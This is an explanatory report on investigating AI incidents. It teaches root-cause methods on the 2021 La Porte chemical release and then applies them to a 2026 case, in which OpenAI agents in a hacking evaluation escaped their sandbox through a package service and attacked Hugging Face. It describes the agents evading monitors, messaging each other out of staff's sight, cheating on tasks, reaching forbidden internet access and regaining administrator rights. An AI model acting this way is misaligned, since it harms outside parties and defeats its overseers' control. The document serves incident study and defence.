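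The key measure of a search like this is recall, the share of real cases it finds. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known, so its recall was at most 75%, and lower if any incidents remain undiscovered. The big search found all four again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that its recall is high. A search that missed three cases in ten would still find all four about a quarter of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the big search.

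A lab can measure recall better by planting invented intrusions among the real transcripts and counting how many the search finds. It could also run two searches that work differently and compare their results. Suppose a keyword search finds 20 events, an AI reader finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The AI reader caught half of what the keyword search found, so it probably catches about half of everything, which puts the total near 30. The two searches together found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same kind of event. It is also unreliable with only four cases, so a lab would have to include milder events.

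A model's written reasoning can cause a monitor to miss an incident. Anthropic tested an existing monitor on the transcript of the PyPI upload, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A lab searching carefully for incidents would check each suspicious transcript both with and without the reasoning.

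### What investigators need and how it disappears

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) group the necessary evidence into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. They note that public databases of AI incidents usually lack sensitive material such as the chain of thought, so investigators must get it from the developer. Their scheme centres on the agent, but an investigator looking for root causes also needs to know what the lab's staff decided.

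The last column of this table lists common ways to lose each kind of evidence rather than fixed retention periods, because how long evidence lasts depends on a lab's settings.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | How a lab can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | What the agent did and wrote | Routine deletion of old runs, or activity that the logging never captured |
| Network logs | Which outside systems the agent reached, and when | Automatic overwriting, often after days or weeks |
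| Prompts and configuration | What the testers told the agent and what they left open | The next edit, if nobody keeps old versions |
| Container images (packaged copies of the software a sandbox starts from) and disks | What the agent had to work with and what it left behind | Automatic deletion of a finished machine, sometimes within minutes |
| Credentials issued | What the agent could open and in whose name | Expiry of the records that show who used them |
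| Model checkpoints (saved copies of a model at one stage of training) | Whether the same model would do it again | Deletion to save storage |
| Staff decisions and messages | Who approved the test, who saw an alert and what they did | Chat systems that delete messages, and fading memories |

A lab should keep evidence for longer than it takes to discover an incident. If a lab keeps network logs for 90 days and discovers a January intrusion in August, it has to rely on the transcript and whatever the victim has saved.

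Transcripts alone can mislead investigators, even when there are many. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, but they had to reconstruct timestamps, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI supplied fuller data only on the third visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. Until then, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of one of the agents' projects, but it was part of an agent's name.

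Many agents stopped early on 12 July, even though they came from two batches with different start times, and METR could not explain why. Someone may have stopped them, or they may have hit a limit. An investigator with the run settings or staff messages might be able to tell which in minutes. Staff messages matter even more in the wiki case, where the dispute is over what OpenAI's staff knew and when.

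### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

Many ways of stopping an agent destroy evidence. Shutting down a machine erases its memory, and reinstalling its software overwrites the disk. When OpenAI took its compromised package service offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage. After the alarm on 19 July, it reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster, including its database and storage. That was reasonable because the agents had administrator access, but investigators can examine what was on those machines only if someone copied it first.

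Leaving everything untouched is dangerous too. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. A lab therefore has to copy the evidence to somewhere no agent can reach and then clear the original, whereas a chemical investigator can close off a wrecked building and come back the next day. OpenAI preserved the files its agents had left at the third company before removing them.

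Cutting a machine's network connection first protects outsiders immediately and leaves the machine's memory and disk intact. Staff can then copy both, end the run and revoke the agent's credentials, keeping a list of them. AISI's response was similar. It quarantined the test environments and later the same day disabled all users' access to the models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Deciding whether to lock away the model itself is harder. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the internal research model behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. It moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. The outside investigators could not query the model at all, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

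In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its most recent model had stopped by itself after realising that its target was real. Its researchers later restarted that model from points in the original transcript and found that it usually carried on attacking, so the original stop may have been luck. Anthropic could discover this only because it could still run the model.

Every new run gives a model another chance to escape, and OpenAI's model had helped to defeat several safeguards in a row. That is a strong reason not to run it for a few weeks, while the lab repairs its sandboxes. It is a weaker reason never to run it again, because the lab then couldn't test whether its repairs would have stopped the model. OpenAI kept the weights, so it can reverse its decision to stop running the model. It could let a few investigators run the model on machines with no outside connection, using simulated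 copies of the systems the model attacked.

AISI can't make this choice alone because the models it tested belong to Anthropic and OpenAI. It can repeat its runs only if both companies keep the exact versions it used and supply them again with the filters switched off.

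## How do investigators get from a timeline to root causes?

A timeline shows the order of events, but not which of them caused the accident or why they happened. Investigators have several methods for working this out, and their choice affects the answer. For example, the facts of a fatal release at a Texas chemical plant in 2021 are simple, but different methods still lead to different causes.

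### The release at La Porte

The LyondellBasell plant in La Porte makes acetic acid. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Release of Acetic Acid and Methyl Iodide Mixture* (2023) begins its account on 24 July 2021, when a technician found a small leak in a pipe carrying methanol to the reactor. A shutdown at a neighbouring unit then forced acetic acid production to stop, and staff decided to use the pause to repair the pipe.

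To repair it safely, staff had to close it off from the reactor. They chose to do this with a plug valve, which opens and closes by turning a plug inside it. LyondellBasell's rules allowed an air-powered valve for this only if workers could close and lock it by hand, so staff planned to remove the valve's actuator, the device that turns the plug, and chain the valve shut.

On 27 July three workers from a contractor, Turn2, came to remove the actuator. Neither company had trained them for the job or given them a written procedure. Four bolts held the actuator's bracket in place. While undoing these, the workers also undid the nuts that held the valve's cover on, not knowing that these nuts kept the pressure in. They then lifted off the actuator and its bracket. When they used a pry bar on a stuck coupling, the plug shot out and about 164,000 pounds of hot acid mixture poured from the reactor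 above them. Two of the workers died, and the third was seriously injured.

### Charting events and conditions

Investigators often begin by turning the timeline into an events-and-causal-factors chart. They draw each event as a box, in chronological order, ending with the accident. Each box contains one actor and one action, without judgement, such as "the foreman fetched a socket set" rather than "the foreman carelessly fetched the wrong tool". Around the boxes they add the conditions that influenced events, such as "the reactor was full". They use dotted lines for anything they only suspect, so that nobody later mistakes it for a fact.

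Investigators can easily overlook relevant conditions. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation* charted what happened before care-home residents went to hospital unexpectedly, including who noticed what as well as who did what. In one case, a relative had noticed swelling and dark urine before a resident's heart attack.

The investigators then identify each entry as a causal factor if, without it, the accident would not have happened or would have been less severe. The chart is complete when each event follows from the earlier entries without a gap. Until then, the team uses the gaps to decide what evidence to look for. Some gaps are never filled. For example, a LyondellBasell operator told the CSB that he had walked with the crew to the actuator before they started, but a Turn2 worker disputed this, and the board could not confirm either account.

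This test produces more causal factors than investigators can use. Without the leaking weld there would have been no repair, and without the neighbouring shutdown the repair might have happened on another day with another crew. Neither is a promising thing to correct. The rule about locking valves also meets the test, and is more interesting because it was a safety rule that created the dangerous job. An investigator could reasonably ask whether a valve with a manual lock would have made the job unnecessary, although none of the CSB's recommendations addresses this.

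Hindsight bias is a problem at this stage because people who know the outcome of an event tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Sending an untrained crew to work on a valve under pressure looks reckless on the chart, but the staff who planned the job expected the crew to take a bracket off the outside of the valve, which should not have involved opening anything. Investigators can limit the bias by recording what each person knew at the time, but they need not excuse every decision. The CSB found four earlier accidents in which workers had taken apart a plug valve in the same way, so anyone who had studied the industry's record could have foreseen the danger.

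### Logic trees and competing explanations

To build a logic tree, the investigator writes the accident at the top, asks what had to be true for it to happen, and then asks the same about each answer. An AND-gate joins conditions that were all necessary, such as the fuel, oxygen and source of ignition that a fire needs. An OR-gate joins alternatives, any one of which would have been enough, such as a spark or a hot surface as the source of ignition. The investigator uses evidence to eliminate alternatives below an OR-gate, and tests each branch below an AND-gate by asking, "Would it have happened without this?"

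The top of a tree for La Porte might look like this:

- The mixture reached the workers because it escaped AND they were standing beside the valve.
- It escaped because the valve was under pressure AND nothing held the plug in place.
- The valve was under pressure because the reactor was full AND nothing separated the two.
- Nothing held the plug in place because the crew had removed the cover nuts.

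The third line is easy to miss on a chart because the reactor was full all along and nobody did anything to it that evening. On the tree, the full reactor is as necessary to the incident as the crew's mistake. LyondellBasell's staff had not considered emptying the reactor first.

A branch can stop at a management failure that the company can correct, or at a normal condition that nobody would want to change, such as oxygen in the air. It must also stop where the evidence runs out. The finished tree shows the team the root causes and the reasoning behind each one, which others can check.

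The "without this" test gives more certain answers about physical causes than about human ones. The plug would certainly have stayed in place if there had been no pressure in the valve, but the CSB concluded only that the accident "might not have occurred" if the workers had been trained, since trained workers also make mistakes. The test can also fail when there were two faults and either would have caused the accident alone. Removing one fault then changes nothing, so an investigator who tests them one at a time wrongly dismisses both.

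When several explanations remain, investigators can compare them in a fact/hypothesis matrix. They list the facts down the side and the possible explanations across the top, then mark whether each fact supports or contradicts each explanation. The CCPS (2019) guidelines include example matrices for a chemical explosion and a cracked pipe. The matrix below uses the CSB's facts to compare explanations for why the crew removed the cover nuts.

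| Fact | They thought the actuator would not come off otherwise | They knew the nuts held pressure but thought the valve was empty | They undid the wrong nuts by a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foreman went to his truck for a socket set to undo these nuts | Supports | Neutral | Contradicts |
| A worker said the parts were "all connected to one another" | Supports | Weighs against | Weighs against |
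| Nothing marked the nuts as dangerous to remove | Supports | Neutral | Supports |

The foreman's trip is the most useful fact, because a slip doesn't usually involve a walk to the truck. One solid contradiction can eliminate an explanation that several facts support. The team can stop when only one explanation remains. If two remain and no further evidence could distinguish them, it should report both.

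### The five whys

The five whys is a much faster method, which began at the carmaker Toyota. The team takes a problem, asks why it happened, and asks why again of each answer until it arrives at a root cause. For La Porte it might go like this:

1. Why did the mixture escape? The plug blew out of the valve.
2. Why? The crew had removed the nuts that held the cover.
3. Why? They didn't know that the nuts kept the pressure in.
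4. Why? Nobody had trained them or given them a procedure.
5. Why? Both companies thought the job was simple.

This analysis goes past the workers' mistake to an assumption their employers shared, and it leads to training and written procedures, both of which the CSB also recommended. But another team could answer the third question by saying that the crew didn't know because nobody had marked the nuts, and that nobody had marked them because valve standards did not require it. A third team might start by asking why the valve was under pressure at all, and arrive at how LyondellBasell assessed risks.

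In *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, Card (2016) makes the same objection with a hospital case in which a patient received someone else's medicine. One chain of whys ends at a badly designed wristband printer and another at a culture of just getting the job done. A full causal tree contains 30 pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, so one or two root causes cover less than 3% of the possible targets for action.

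Card also objects to the assumption that the last why is the best place to act. A perfect safeguard, if one existed, would do the most good close to the accident. LyondellBasell's response to the La Porte accident supports this. The company fitted tamper-resistant devices to the cover fasteners of similar valves in the unit, which should help even if the next crew is untrained and its managers still think the job is simple.

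Even a correct chain of causes can lead to an unworkable remedy. In a popular teaching example, a monument in Washington deteriorates because its lights attract midges, and cleaning up after them wears away the stone. Card cites an investigation by Joel Gross, who found that this version gets many details wrong, including the monument, which was the Lincoln Memorial. Turning the lights on an hour later reduced the midges by about 85%, but tourists who came to take photographs complained every day, and the change was reversed.

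Supporters of the method can answer some of these criticisms. They point out that the number five is only a guide, and that Toyota's own engineers are supposed to observe the problem rather than deduce answers at a desk. *Applying the Toyota production system*, a hospital study, requires the root cause to match data from the workplace, and says the team should be able to follow the chain forwards from that cause to the original problem. The second check catches chains whose steps don't follow from one another, but it can't reveal a missing chain, and all three chains for La Porte would pass it.

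Card wants hospitals to stop using the five whys to investigate incidents and keep it for teaching. That is right for fatal accidents but seems too strict for minor faults, where the realistic alternative is often no analysis at all. A team can also avoid the method's worst weakness by following every plausible answer instead of just one, although the result is then a small logic tree.

### Checklists, and finding what you look for

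A predefined cause tree lists possible root causes. For each causal factor on the chart, investigators work down the tree, crossing off branches that don't apply, and stop at the most specific categories that fit the evidence. For "the crew removed the cover nuts", they would probably select no procedure, no training, poor labelling and inadequate supervision.

The result is less original than a good logic tree but easier to compare across incidents. A company that uses the same categories for every incident can count how often poor labelling contributes. A list also reminds engineers to consider management and human factors, which they might otherwise neglect.

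The weakness of working from a list of causes is that investigators rarely find one that isn't on it. Safety researchers call the general problem "what you look for is what you find". A bulletin from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, applies this to the accident models that underlie investigation methods and that investigators rarely recognise. Most methods assume that one thing causes another in a line, and the bulletin argues that modern plants are too complex and interconnected for this. Investigators' manuals also tend to assume that causes form chains, even if several chains combine, and the causes investigators report reflect that assumption.

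No method avoids this completely, since an investigator has to look for something, but a company can find out what its usual method misses. Sweden's nuclear industry had relied on one method since the 1990s, and the country's nuclear inspectorate wanted to know how well it found root causes compared with others. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) surveyed the alternatives for the inspectorate. Wood and Allford describe a comparison of 18 methods that went further, because each team applied at least two of them to the same accident.

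### The AcciMap

The AcciMap grew out of the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who argued that accidents arise from decisions throughout society, not only at the site. The investigator draws horizontal levels, from equipment at the bottom to government at the top, and places each causal factor at the level of the people who controlled it. The investigator then draws arrows from causes to effects, checks each arrow with the "without this" test, and looks for higher-level decisions that shaped those already on the map.

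The CSB attached an AcciMap of the La Porte accident to its report. The following table is a simpler reconstruction based on the board's written findings, not a copy of that diagram.

| Level | Causes at La Porte |
|---|---|
| Government and regulators | The CSB made no finding about them |
| Standards bodies and valve makers | Standards did not require marks on the parts that hold pressure, and the newer valve design did not prevent the mistake |
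| Company management | LyondellBasell had no procedure for the job, did not adequately assess the risk and did not sufficiently check the crew's competence; Turn2 did not train the crew for it |
| Planning and supervision | Staff chose to remove the actuator with the reactor full, and nobody from LyondellBasell oversaw the work |
| The crew | They removed the cover nuts and used a pry bar on the coupling |
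| Equipment | The nuts had no marks, and the valve was under a pressure of 130 pounds per square inch |

The five whys traced one chain of causes through these facts and ended with the two companies. The AcciMap shows that chain alongside the others and extends it to organisations that had no contact with the crew. The CSB made six recommendations to five bodies: LyondellBasell, Turn2, two organisations that write valve standards and the valve makers' trade association. The recommendations to the standards bodies could matter most, because they could protect workers at plants where nobody has heard of the accident.

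The earlier accidents also belong on the map. They include a 1980 explosion that killed six people at an Amoco plant and a 2016 fire that burned four workers at an ExxonMobil refinery. In 2013, a contract worker at another company's plant in La Porte was burned after undoing the wrong bolts. That company's investigation attributed the accident partly to the lack of qualified supervision and of a procedure for the job. LyondellBasell's crew, also in La Porte, lacked both eight years later, and the CSB's findings do not explain why the lesson had not reached LyondellBasell.

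An investigator can keep adding levels until almost anything counts as a cause. It is sensible to stop where an arrow would rest on speculation, or where no identifiable organisation could make a change. An empty level also needs an explanation. The CSB may have found nothing wrong with the regulators, or it may not have examined them closely.

Analysts rely heavily on judgement to draw the arrows, and the method has no standard version. Two teams in the European comparison said that other analysts would reach more or less the same result, but nobody tested this. A map that spreads causes widely can also leave nobody feeling responsible, so each recommendation needs a named recipient, as the CSB's recommendations do.

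### CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) from the idea that safety is a matter of control. In this view an accident happens because the people and machines that should have kept a system within safe limits failed to do so. It can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. The analysis has five steps:

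1. Define the system, the loss and the hazard, and state the safety limits that should have prevented the loss.
2. Draw the control structure: who gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each controller, establish what it did or failed to do, and why that seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, commercial pressure or gradual change.
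5. Recommend changes to the structure.

At La Porte, the limit was that nobody should open the valve while it was under pressure. LyondellBasell controlled the work by issuing a permit, but got almost no information back. It relied on Turn2's statement that the crew was qualified, and had nobody there to notice when the cover nuts came off. The operator who left the crew alone had no reason to expect that they would open the valve. Investigators can therefore replace "nobody supervised the crew" with a more specific fault, which is that the permit system assumed the job would go as planned and had no way to detect that it hadn't.

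CAST protects well against hindsight bias because the analyst has to explain why each action seemed reasonable. The analyst can stop once they have an explanation for each controller and their recommendations would change the conditions behind those explanations. Finding these explanations requires candid interviews and access to managers' reasoning, which companies may be reluctant to provide. CAST also doesn't rank causes, so a company with a limited budget has to set priorities some other way.

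Card lists CAST among the better alternatives to the five whys and quotes Leveson, who calls the five whys perhaps the most simplistic technique. Leveson developed CAST, so she has an interest in the comparison, but the criticism is valid without her endorsement.

### Does root cause analysis prevent accidents?

Medicine has had the most discouraging experience with root cause analysis. The body that accredits American hospitals has required it for serious incidents since 1995. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites a study by Kellogg and colleagues in which the analyses most often led to more training and reminders of existing policy. The hospitals rarely redesigned a process, although a redesign would have been more likely to last. Card found little evidence that root cause analysis, as currently practiced, improves patient outcomes.

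*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) sets out eight challenges. Investigations are often of poor quality and settle on a single cause. People use them to pursue or avoid other agendas, and hospitals treat each incident in isolation. The name encourages some of this by suggesting that there is one root. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of investigations in community mental health, found similar complaints, including that root causes rarely emerge and that the method is poorly suited to rare, complex events such as suicide.

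Peerally and colleagues argue that healthcare borrowed the method without enough attention to what made it work in other industries, though they do not conclude that hospitals should give it up. AI labs could easily repeat that mistake. Chemical plants have an advantage because engineers can often redesign the equipment. The remedies at La Porte included training and procedures, which disappointed in hospitals, but also valves that make the error there harder to commit.

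A good analysis does not guarantee a good remedy, whatever the industry. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, 2010) argues that the cognitive and political biases researchers usually emphasise are not the only influences on how findings become remedies. A team may also stop at a cause that suits everyone because the next one is outside its authority. The CSB can make recommendations directly to a standards body, whereas a plant's own investigators might regard the valve's design as something they cannot change.

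### Matching the method to the incident

The more thorough methods take time. In the European comparison, one team finished a CAST analysis in days but needed weeks for an AcciMap, and another team needed months for a fault tree, a close relative of the logic tree. These were exercises on past accidents, so they are only a rough guide to how long a live investigation would take.

Wood and Allford set the depth of an investigation by combining how likely the event is to happen again with how serious its consequences were or could have been. The last column lists a reasonable method for each depth, though Wood and Allford do not assign methods themselves.

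| Depth | Type of incident | Who investigates | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Minor, and unlikely to recur | The unit where it happened | A short timeline and the five whys, with more than one branch |
| Low | Minor but could well recur, or serious but unlikely to | The section | An events-and-causal-factors chart and a predefined tree |
| Medium | Serious and could well recur, or major but unlikely to | A team from the whole site | A chart and a logic tree, with a matrix for disputed facts |
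| High | Major and could well recur, or fatal | A team led from the wider organisation | A chart and a logic tree, followed by an AcciMap or CAST |

An AcciMap is the better choice when several organisations contributed to the incident, and CAST is better when investigators need to explain why competent people allowed something unsafe. Barrier methods, which examine the safeguards that failed, can supplement either.

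An incident's potential consequences help determine how deeply to investigate it, so a near miss can need the deepest investigation. LyondellBasell would still have had good reason to draw the AcciMap if a Turn2 worker had noticed the loose cover in time.

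## What does causal analysis show about the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

The attack on Hugging Face is a good case for these methods because several parties have published detailed accounts of it. OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on 26 August 2026, and METR's investigators released their findings the same day. Hugging Face had already published a timeline with times to the minute. Much less is public about what OpenAI's staff thought and decided, so some branches of the causal tree end in unanswered questions.

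### What happened, in order

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task points an agent to a software vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a flag. Most of the problematic activity went through OpenAI's internal package service.

The timeline below follows OpenAI's technical report. For events inside Hugging Face, it also uses the company's own timeline, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises. The entry for 11 June comes from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Times are in UTC.

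| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote a file to the package service, the first known case | |
| 12 May | An agent in training lacked a file it needed and left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, which turned the service into a message board | |
| 26 May | Agents used the package service to reach the open internet | Around this time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
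| 11 June | | OpenAI began training the research model that later drove the attack |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service | |
| 27 June | | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the package service crash | Responders found the compromise and took the service offline |
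| 6 July | | OpenAI brought a rebuilt service online, which also wiped the message board |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 and later set up a new message board | |
| 9 July | Agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, and used it as a base | |
| 10 July | An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that had been left in public, and shared them on the board | |
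| 11–12 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and spread through them | Hugging Face's security tools produced signals, but nobody connected them in time |
| 13 July | Agents copied private source code | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Agents took control of a research cluster (a group of linked machines) at OpenAI | An alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs |
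| 20 July | | The two companies compared findings and realised that they were investigating the same attack |

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, according to METR. About 1,200 of them communicated on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. The attacking agents ran commands on 41 of the production machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. They got from the first of these machines to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

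Hugging Face dated 44% of the actions it reconstructed to 11 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half.

The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test, according to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that this figure is easy to misread because it does not measure how far the intrusion went. The agents also took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

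The two companies' timelines differ in places. Hugging Face's shows agents running commands with full control of the Modal customer's application from 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI's shows them first running code there at 08:30. This does not change the order of the main events, but an investigator would have to resolve it before deciding which agent did something first. The file of 20 April is also unexplained. OpenAI lists it in a table of events but begins its narrative on 8 May.

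### Three warnings before the intrusion

People at OpenAI saw signs of the problem three times before the agents got into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team saw them or whom that team told. The board stayed up, and about two weeks later OpenAI began training the research model with access to the same service.

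On 27 June, responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network, but on-call staff let the run continue. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the evening before and kept them for another week, until the service crashed. It is unclear whether the responders knew about those rights.

The response of 5 July was the most thorough of the three, but staff treated the event as a server break-in. The people leading the response did not know about the message board, although responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person knew.

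Some press accounts are imprecise about these events. People did spot the activity, although Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that OpenAI missed chances to do so. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, is more accurate in writing that the company also failed to act on warning signs. The May activity began in training runs, and the decision to let an evaluation continue came a month later, on 27 June. The summary of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, combines the two events when it states that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run.

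OpenAI's three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all came on weekends, the second during the Independence Day holiday. The agents also spread through Hugging Face over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's repairs include alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI has not said whether weekend staffing affected its decisions, so an investigator should ask.

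This evidence does not prove that the staff were careless. On 27 June, they may have thought that scanning a network was normal for a hacking test. That is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the reasons for the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains no reasoning by employees. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot complete the step of a CAST analysis that explains why each decision seemed sensible at the time.

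### A logic tree

The top of a logic tree for the intrusion might look like this:

- Agents compromised Hugging Face because they wanted something they expected to find there AND they could reach it AND its defences failed AND nobody stopped them in time.
- They wanted something from it because they were stuck on their tasks AND they did not give up.
- They could reach it because the package service had access to the internet AND the agents found flaws in that service.
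- Its defences failed because they had weaknesses of their own AND hundreds of agents could pool what they discovered.
- Nobody stopped them in time because no monitor was reading their reasoning AND OpenAI had resumed testing without connecting the earlier warnings.

Each branch needs the counterfactual test: would the intrusion have happened without this?

Without unsolvable tasks, the incident probably would not have happened, or not on this scale. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. METR describes how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led them to the package service and then to the board. Without those tasks, there might have been too few agents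 on the board to carry out the attack. This is an inference, since some of the agents had solvable tasks and a single agent can start a message board.

It is also unclear how many tasks were impossible. METR cites an estimate by the ExploitGym team of 30–40%, or about 270 to 360 tasks, well above OpenAI's count of 198. That count may be too low because models got the right flag for some impossible tasks by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got the flag.

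The agents also needed Hugging Face less than early accounts implied. OpenAI's first statement said they were after the test's solutions. By August, OpenAI had found that most of them already had the right flag but believed the scorer would reject it if they had cheated. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. They were wrong about the scorer and could have passed by submitting the flag. Their mistake meets the counterfactual test for a cause, but correcting it would be a poor remedy, since OpenAI would have to tell agents that the scorer would accept the flag even if they had cheated.

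The shared credential was not necessary for the intrusion. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the package service. They used it to run the first message board, without any hacking, and to gain administrator rights on 26 June. OpenAI removed the credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had built a board that did not need it. In effect, OpenAI had accidentally tested whether the intrusion would happen without the credential, and it did. The broader necessary condition was that agents OpenAI meant to keep apart all used one service, which METR understands was not designed to isolate its users from one another.

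The credential may still have contributed indirectly. The research model was in training while the first board was up. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication increased during one of the training runs behind that model, and it believes that training reinforced the behaviour. If so, the credential helped agents create the first board, the board helped shape the model, and the model's agents built another board after the credential was gone. An events chart would show this link as a dotted line because it is unconfirmed. To confirm it, researchers would have to train a similar model without access to a board and see whether it behaved differently.

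**The indirect route to the internet** passes the test most clearly. On 9 July, an agent tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then went through the package service instead. Without any path to the internet, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the package service the agents' "principal" route, so they may have had another.

OpenAI could not have patched unknown flaws in advance, but agents had been getting out through the same service since May. A plausible root cause is that OpenAI treated the service as a safeguard, because it kept agents from contacting public package sites directly, and did not reassess it after agents started using it to get out. This is also an inference, since OpenAI has not published a risk assessment for the service.

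OpenAI did not monitor the agents' chain of thought in these evaluations, although they ran with fewer safeguards than its products. Before the incident, it was already doing so in many training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the test favours the monitors because OpenAI had improved their ability to catch this behaviour after studying the incident.

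On 27 June, staff had an alert, understood much of what it meant and let the run continue. Monitoring would probably have prevented the intrusion only if staff also had a rule for when to stop a run.

**OpenAI handled the warnings separately.** Stopping the run on 27 June would not have prevented the intrusion, which came from runs that OpenAI started on or after 7 July. If OpenAI had kept these tests stopped until somebody could explain how agents were communicating and getting out, the intrusion would not have happened that week. Whether it would have happened later depends on whether the explanation led to a better sandbox. Instead, OpenAI resumed testing about two days after taking the service offline, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

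This branch ends at a well-supported root cause, which is that OpenAI had no reliable way to combine what an internal team, the on-call staff and the incident leaders each knew. The company now accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

**Hugging Face's weaknesses** also pass the test. The agents got in through flaws in the system that processes users' datasets, then spread using a shared account that someone had mistakenly given far too many rights. noze argues that this ordinary error did more damage than any of the previously unknown software flaws.

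Hugging Face also failed to connect its warnings in time, but it had a harder job. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying it had to correlate thousands of faint signals across several systems while the attack continued. OpenAI had a few strong signals spread over about six weeks. Repairing Hugging Face's systems would not protect the next target. During the same campaign, the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

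### The causes on an AcciMap

The AcciMap below separates the decisions of engineers, executives and outsiders, which are mixed together in the tree. The last column of the AcciMap shows how strong the public evidence is.

| Level | Causes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Government and regulators | European rules may not have covered a model that OpenAI used only internally | Unsettled |
| Outside organisations | ExploitGym contained impossible tasks; the package software had unknown flaws; credentials were left in public; a Modal customer left an application open; Hugging Face had weaknesses of its own | Established |
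| OpenAI's executives | They reportedly put the speed of testing ahead of a request for closer monitoring | Press report; the link to this incident is unsettled |
| OpenAI's research and security teams | They gave agents a shared service, ran no reasoning monitors on these tests, handled warnings separately and resumed testing quickly | Decisions established, reasons unknown |
| The agents | They shared discoveries, left the sandbox and attacked outsiders | Actions established; the role of training is partly inferred |
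| Equipment | The package service had access to the internet and did not keep agents apart | Established |

The entry for executives is based on a New York Times report of 29 September. Marcus (2026) reproduces the report's opening in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives because they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say that no extra security measures followed.

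The newspaper saw the messages, so there is fairly good evidence that the exchange took place, but the evidence connecting it to the attack is weaker. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the activity, so a release deadline does not obviously explain how the company tested it. The deadline could, however, have affected the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in the same environment. An investigator would mark the causal links from the executives' reply to the missing monitors and the quick restart as tentative, and then request the emails.

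The regulatory entry on the map is weaker still. Even if European rules did not cover the model, nobody has shown that a rule would have led OpenAI to monitor these tests or keep them stopped, so it belongs there only as a question.

### Was it a rare confluence of events?

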